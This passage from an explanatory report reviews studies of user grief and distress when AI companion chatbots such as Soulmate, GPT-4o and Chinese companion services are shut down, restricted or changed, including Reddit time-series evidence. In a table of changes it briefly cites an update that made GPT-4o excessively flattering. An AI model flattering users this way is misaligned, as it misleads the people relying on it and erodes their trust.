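Having a way back reduced mourning by about 12 points for a companion that had turned cold, but mourning remained well above the level for an unchanged companion. In a second experiment, people also reported some mourning after an imagined improvement. They reported more when the improvement let the companion love hundreds of other users at once than when it made the companion better at conversation. So a company could upset users with an update that its engineers consider an improvement.

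These experiments are better evidence of cause than the Reddit posts, but the participants only imagined losing a chatbot. They might overestimate how long they would grieve, or fail to foresee how empty their evenings would be.

### Soulmate and GPT-4o

When the companion app Soulmate closed, its users lost all access to it. Jaime Banks collected written answers from 58 of them around the time of the shutdown. *Disrupted Companionship* reports that most found the loss complex, both emotionally and technologically, and often described it as a literal or metaphorical death. Many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. The answers show how deeply some users felt the loss, but not how common such grief was among Soulmate's users or how long it lasted.

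Losing a general-purpose assistant can cause similar grief. In August 2025, OpenAI removed users' access to GPT-4o when it released GPT-5. ChatGPT still worked, but some users had come to see GPT-4o as a friend, and they protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Huiqian Lai analyzed the protests and found that people objected both because they relied on the model for practical purposes and because they considered it an irreplaceable companion.

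GPT-4o's users and the volunteers in the abstention trial all used ChatGPT, and their experiences suggest that the effect of losing it depends heavily on the role it played in the person's life. A volunteer who can't ask it for a recipe may ring her mother instead, while a man who talked to GPT-4o every night about his divorce may have nobody else to talk to.

### Companions lost in China in 2026

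On 10 April 2026, five Chinese state agencies issued rules on chatbots that simulate a human personality and have sustained emotional interactions with users. From 15 July, the rules banned virtual partners and relatives for minors, but not for adults. They also barred companies from encouraging emotional dependence that damages people's real relationships. Companies had to let users copy their chat histories and had to give advance notice of a closure where possible, but the rules set no minimum notice period.

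Several companies withdrew the characters that users had created or befriended. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao on 30 June, and ByteDance and Alibaba removed them from Doubao and Qianwen in July. ByteDance announced that Doubao users could still view and save their conversations until October, whereas Alibaba told Qianwen users to save everything before the shutdown. Other companion services, such as Maoxiang and Xingye, kept running with new restrictions, so it is unclear how far the rules forced the withdrawals and how far the companies had commercial reasons.

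In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 89 posts on the social network RedNote and more than 3,400 comments and replies. Some users kept their old accounts in case the companion came back. Others copied the companion's description and their conversations to another service, or tried to rebuild it on their own computers. Volunteers helped strangers save their chat histories.

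A saved history did not always bring back the same companion. One person said the companion's manner changed after the move, and it felt like losing a lover for a second time. Another found that the conversation still came naturally and the details of earlier chats remained. Some gave up on the relationship, including one who said goodbye and resolved to rely on themselves.

Several users rejected the idea that the withdrawals protected them. One argued that people may turn to AI because they have no other emotional support, so taking it away leaves them with even less. This is a reasonable objection to assuming that people who lose a chatbot will replace it with human company, but it doesn't show that the chatbot had been helping them.

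### Which changes cause the most distress?

The cases differ in so many ways that comparing two of them reveals little. *Disrupted Companionship* examines 30 changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. The last column of the table shows how many of these changes removed or seriously restricted something that helped people maintain the relationship, such as a particular character, a form of intimacy or enough time to talk.

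| Kind of change | Example | Number | Relationship interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure, or removal of a character or model | Soulmate shuts down | 11 | 11 |
| Limits on the amount or history of chat | Chai shows only the last 14 days of conversation | 7 | 4 |
| Limits on what people can discuss or roleplay | Character.AI restricts romance for teenagers | 5 | 5 |
| New model behind the same companion | An update makes GPT-4o excessively flattering | 4 | 1 |
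| Loss of one way to reach the companion | SpicyChat disappears from iPhones | 2 | 0 |
| Removal of a feature | Replika removes erotic roleplay | 1 | 1 |

For 19 of these changes, the researchers had enough Reddit posts to measure the response. They collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it, and flagged signs of distress with the same kind of programs as the earlier study of Replika users on Reddit. They then used an interrupted time-series model, which estimates what would have happened without the change and looks for a departure from it:

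flagged language = usual level + earlier trend + shifts in other forums + jump + (change in trend × days since)

The other forums covered films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. They help account for events that affected all of Reddit, such as holidays or a week of frightening news.

After the average change, the odds that a post contained anxious language rose by about 10%, suicidal language by 11.5% and stressed language by 6%. These increases are modest. If the programs had flagged 20 of every 1,000 posts for suicidal language before a change, they would flag about 22 afterwards. The estimate for suicidal language is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from a slight fall to a rise of about 25%. The average change had no clear effect on language about loneliness or depression.

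But some changes were followed by more distress than others. The next table shows how much larger the immediate rise in odds was for changes with each characteristic.

| Characteristic of the change | Suicidal language | Loneliness | Depression | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It interrupted the relationship | +46% | +35% | +10% | +12% |
| The company gave no practical help | No clear difference | +49% | +8% | No clear difference |
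| The company explained it poorly or too late | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference at first | No clear difference |

Practical help included letting people export their conversations, move a companion elsewhere or keep using an older model for a while, but an apology didn't count. The results support the idea that people suffer more when they lose the relationship itself and can't preserve any of it.

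However, 19 changes are very few for separating the effects of these characteristics. A company that offers no help may also be failing, or its users may already have been furious with it. Disruptions to products for children or people with health problems showed no clear extra effect, but this may be because many of those affected don't post on Reddit. The robot Moxie, for example, was made for children aged five to ten.

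### Why the most upset users are easiest to find

People who hardly mind losing a chatbot have little reason to write about it. Suppose, hypothetically, that an app with 10,000 users closes and 500 of them are devastated. If half of those 500 post about it on a forum, but only 2% of the other 9,500 do, there will be posts from 250 devastated users and 190 others. Devastated users would then be more than half of those posting, but only 5% of all users.

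Posts per day in Replika's forums quadrupled after the 2023 change, so an increase in the share of distressed posts could come partly from upset people who had rarely posted before, not only from regular members feeling worse. The list of disruptions in *Disrupted Companionship* has a similar bias. It includes only changes that had provoked a documented negative reaction, except where people had lost access to a companion.

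The programs may also classify posts that only discuss a crisis as posts from someone in crisis. Character.AI restricted teenagers' access after the suicide of a 14-year-old user, and people discussing why might use many of the same words as someone who was suicidal. During the Replika episode, moderators sensibly posted links to suicide prevention hotlines, but those posts could also raise the count.

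The data can also understate the most serious harm, because people who die or become too depressed to write stop posting. Yuan and colleagues could no longer open 31 of the 120 posts they had selected, and the loss was heaviest among posts written after the mid-July shutdown. Some users may have deleted their posts because they felt better or because they couldn't bear to see them.

### Who suffers, and for how long?

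Strong attachment is the best-supported warning sign. De Freitas and colleagues surveyed 101 Replika users, who felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend but less close than to a close relative. Those in a romantic relationship with their Replika felt closer to it than those who saw it as a friend. In another survey, 120 users expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app, car or game character, but less than a pet. The researchers recruited both groups from online communities of Replika users, so less devoted users might expect to mourn much less.

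Attachment and loneliness are different. A married man might be deeply attached to a companion chatbot and recover quickly from losing it with his wife's help, while an isolated widow who was less attached might miss it for months because she has no one else at home to talk to. None of these researchers measured users' loneliness or depression before the loss and followed the same people afterwards, so their work can't show whether lonely or depressed users suffer more.

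The forum data suggest that some of the distress fades quickly. Where companies gave no practical help, the extra language about loneliness declined by 3.8% a day and would have disappeared after about ten days if the decline had continued. On the same assumption, the extra depressive language after interrupted relationships would have disappeared in about a week. The extra suicidal language did not clearly decline within the 14 days.

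But the posts on a forum can become calmer while its members are still upset, because people may leave, get tired of the subject or move to a forum about another chatbot. In the Replika data, the share of negative posts stayed above its earlier level on almost every day until the end of February. Yuan and colleagues stopped collecting posts less than four weeks after the July shutdown. Grief could last much longer than any of these studies did, particularly for someone who had talked to the same companion every day for three years.

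Data on people who quit by choice, like those who had left Character.AI by the time of Zhang and colleagues' follow-up survey, can't fill this gap, because those people may have been ready to move on.

### Does warning people help?

Advance warning probably softens the loss a little. In an experiment by Gahui Kim and colleagues, described in *Disrupted Companionship*, people who knew an immersive interaction with an AI was about to end felt less loss than people whose interaction ended suddenly. The difference was greatest among the most attached people. But losing a companion after years is a much larger loss than having an interaction end in an experiment.

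Evidence from actual closures is weaker. Poorly explained changes did not produce a larger immediate rise in distress on Reddit than other changes, although depressive language grew by an extra 1.4% a day afterwards. Soulmate gave about a week's notice before closing, but many users still described the closure as a death. Moxie's makers also gave notice and released software to preserve the robot's basic functions, but the closure was still a heavy emotional and technical burden for families.

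Advance notice could also make some of the grief start earlier. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, sadness about the conversations ending rose most in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot. Notice might still be worthwhile if it gives people time to save their conversations, say goodbye and arrange to see someone.

*“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) argues that companies should plan for the end of users' relationships with chatbots, and reports that no platform has deliberately designed for it. A forum post, *[Paper] What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, lists similar proposals from a paper, including clear explanations, a deliberate farewell and a "sunset mode" that winds the companion down gradually. Researchers have not shown that these ideas work, so they still need testing.

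### Stopping gradually or all at once

The evidence here doesn't establish that cutting down gradually is kinder than stopping abruptly, though it seems to be. Everyone in the abstention trial stopped abruptly, and the studies of imposed losses did not compare the two approaches among lonely or depressed people.

Character.AI came closest to a gradual withdrawal. In late 2025, it first limited users under 18 to two hours of conversation a day and then ended their access to open-ended chat. Some users still found the loss highly distressing. Without a similar group who lost access overnight, it is impossible to tell whether the two-hour limit helped, did nothing or prolonged the distress.

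A useful trial would recruit lonely or depressed people who use a companion chatbot every day and want to cut down. Researchers would randomly assign them to carry on for now, stop at once or reduce their use over six weeks, with a clinician available to all. The researchers would need to follow everyone for several months after the last group had stopped. If they measured distress after only three weeks, gradual reduction might look better because those participants still had their chatbot.

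### Does grief show that the chatbot was helping?

People can miss something that did them no good, so distress after losing a chatbot doesn't prove that it was good for them, although users and journalists often treat it as proof. Someone who gives up coffee may have a headache for days, whether or not coffee had improved their life. Someone may also grieve over a relationship that had been making them unhappy.

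The following hypothetical users match each other on loneliness, scored out of 32, both while using a companion and a week after losing it.

| Effect of the chatbot | If they had never used it | While using it | A week after losing it | Six months after losing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It helped | 24 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| It had no effect | 20 | 20 | 26 | 20 |
| It did harm | 17 | 20 | 26 | 17 |

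All three become 6 points lonelier in the first week. Researchers who looked only at that week could not tell that the chatbot had helped the first person and harmed the third. They would need to know how each person would have fared without the chatbot, which nobody can observe directly. The six-month scores show this in the example, but in real life a painful loss might have lasting effects, or the person might have found another chatbot by then.

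Removing even a harmful chatbot can be dangerous. In the same example, the third person eventually becomes less lonely without it, but is first much lonelier for a week. For someone with suicidal thoughts, that week could matter more than the later improvement. Thirty students in Maples and colleagues' survey credited Replika with stopping them from attempting suicide. If even a few were right, taking it away without offering other support could have put them at serious risk.

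The abstention trial also doesn't show that withdrawal is safe for everyone, because the small average benefit could hide serious harm to a minority. The trial provides no evidence of such harm, but people who depend on a chatbot for company seem the most likely to be harmed. Few of them would probably have volunteered to give it up, but a company that shuts down its chatbot cuts them off along with everyone else.
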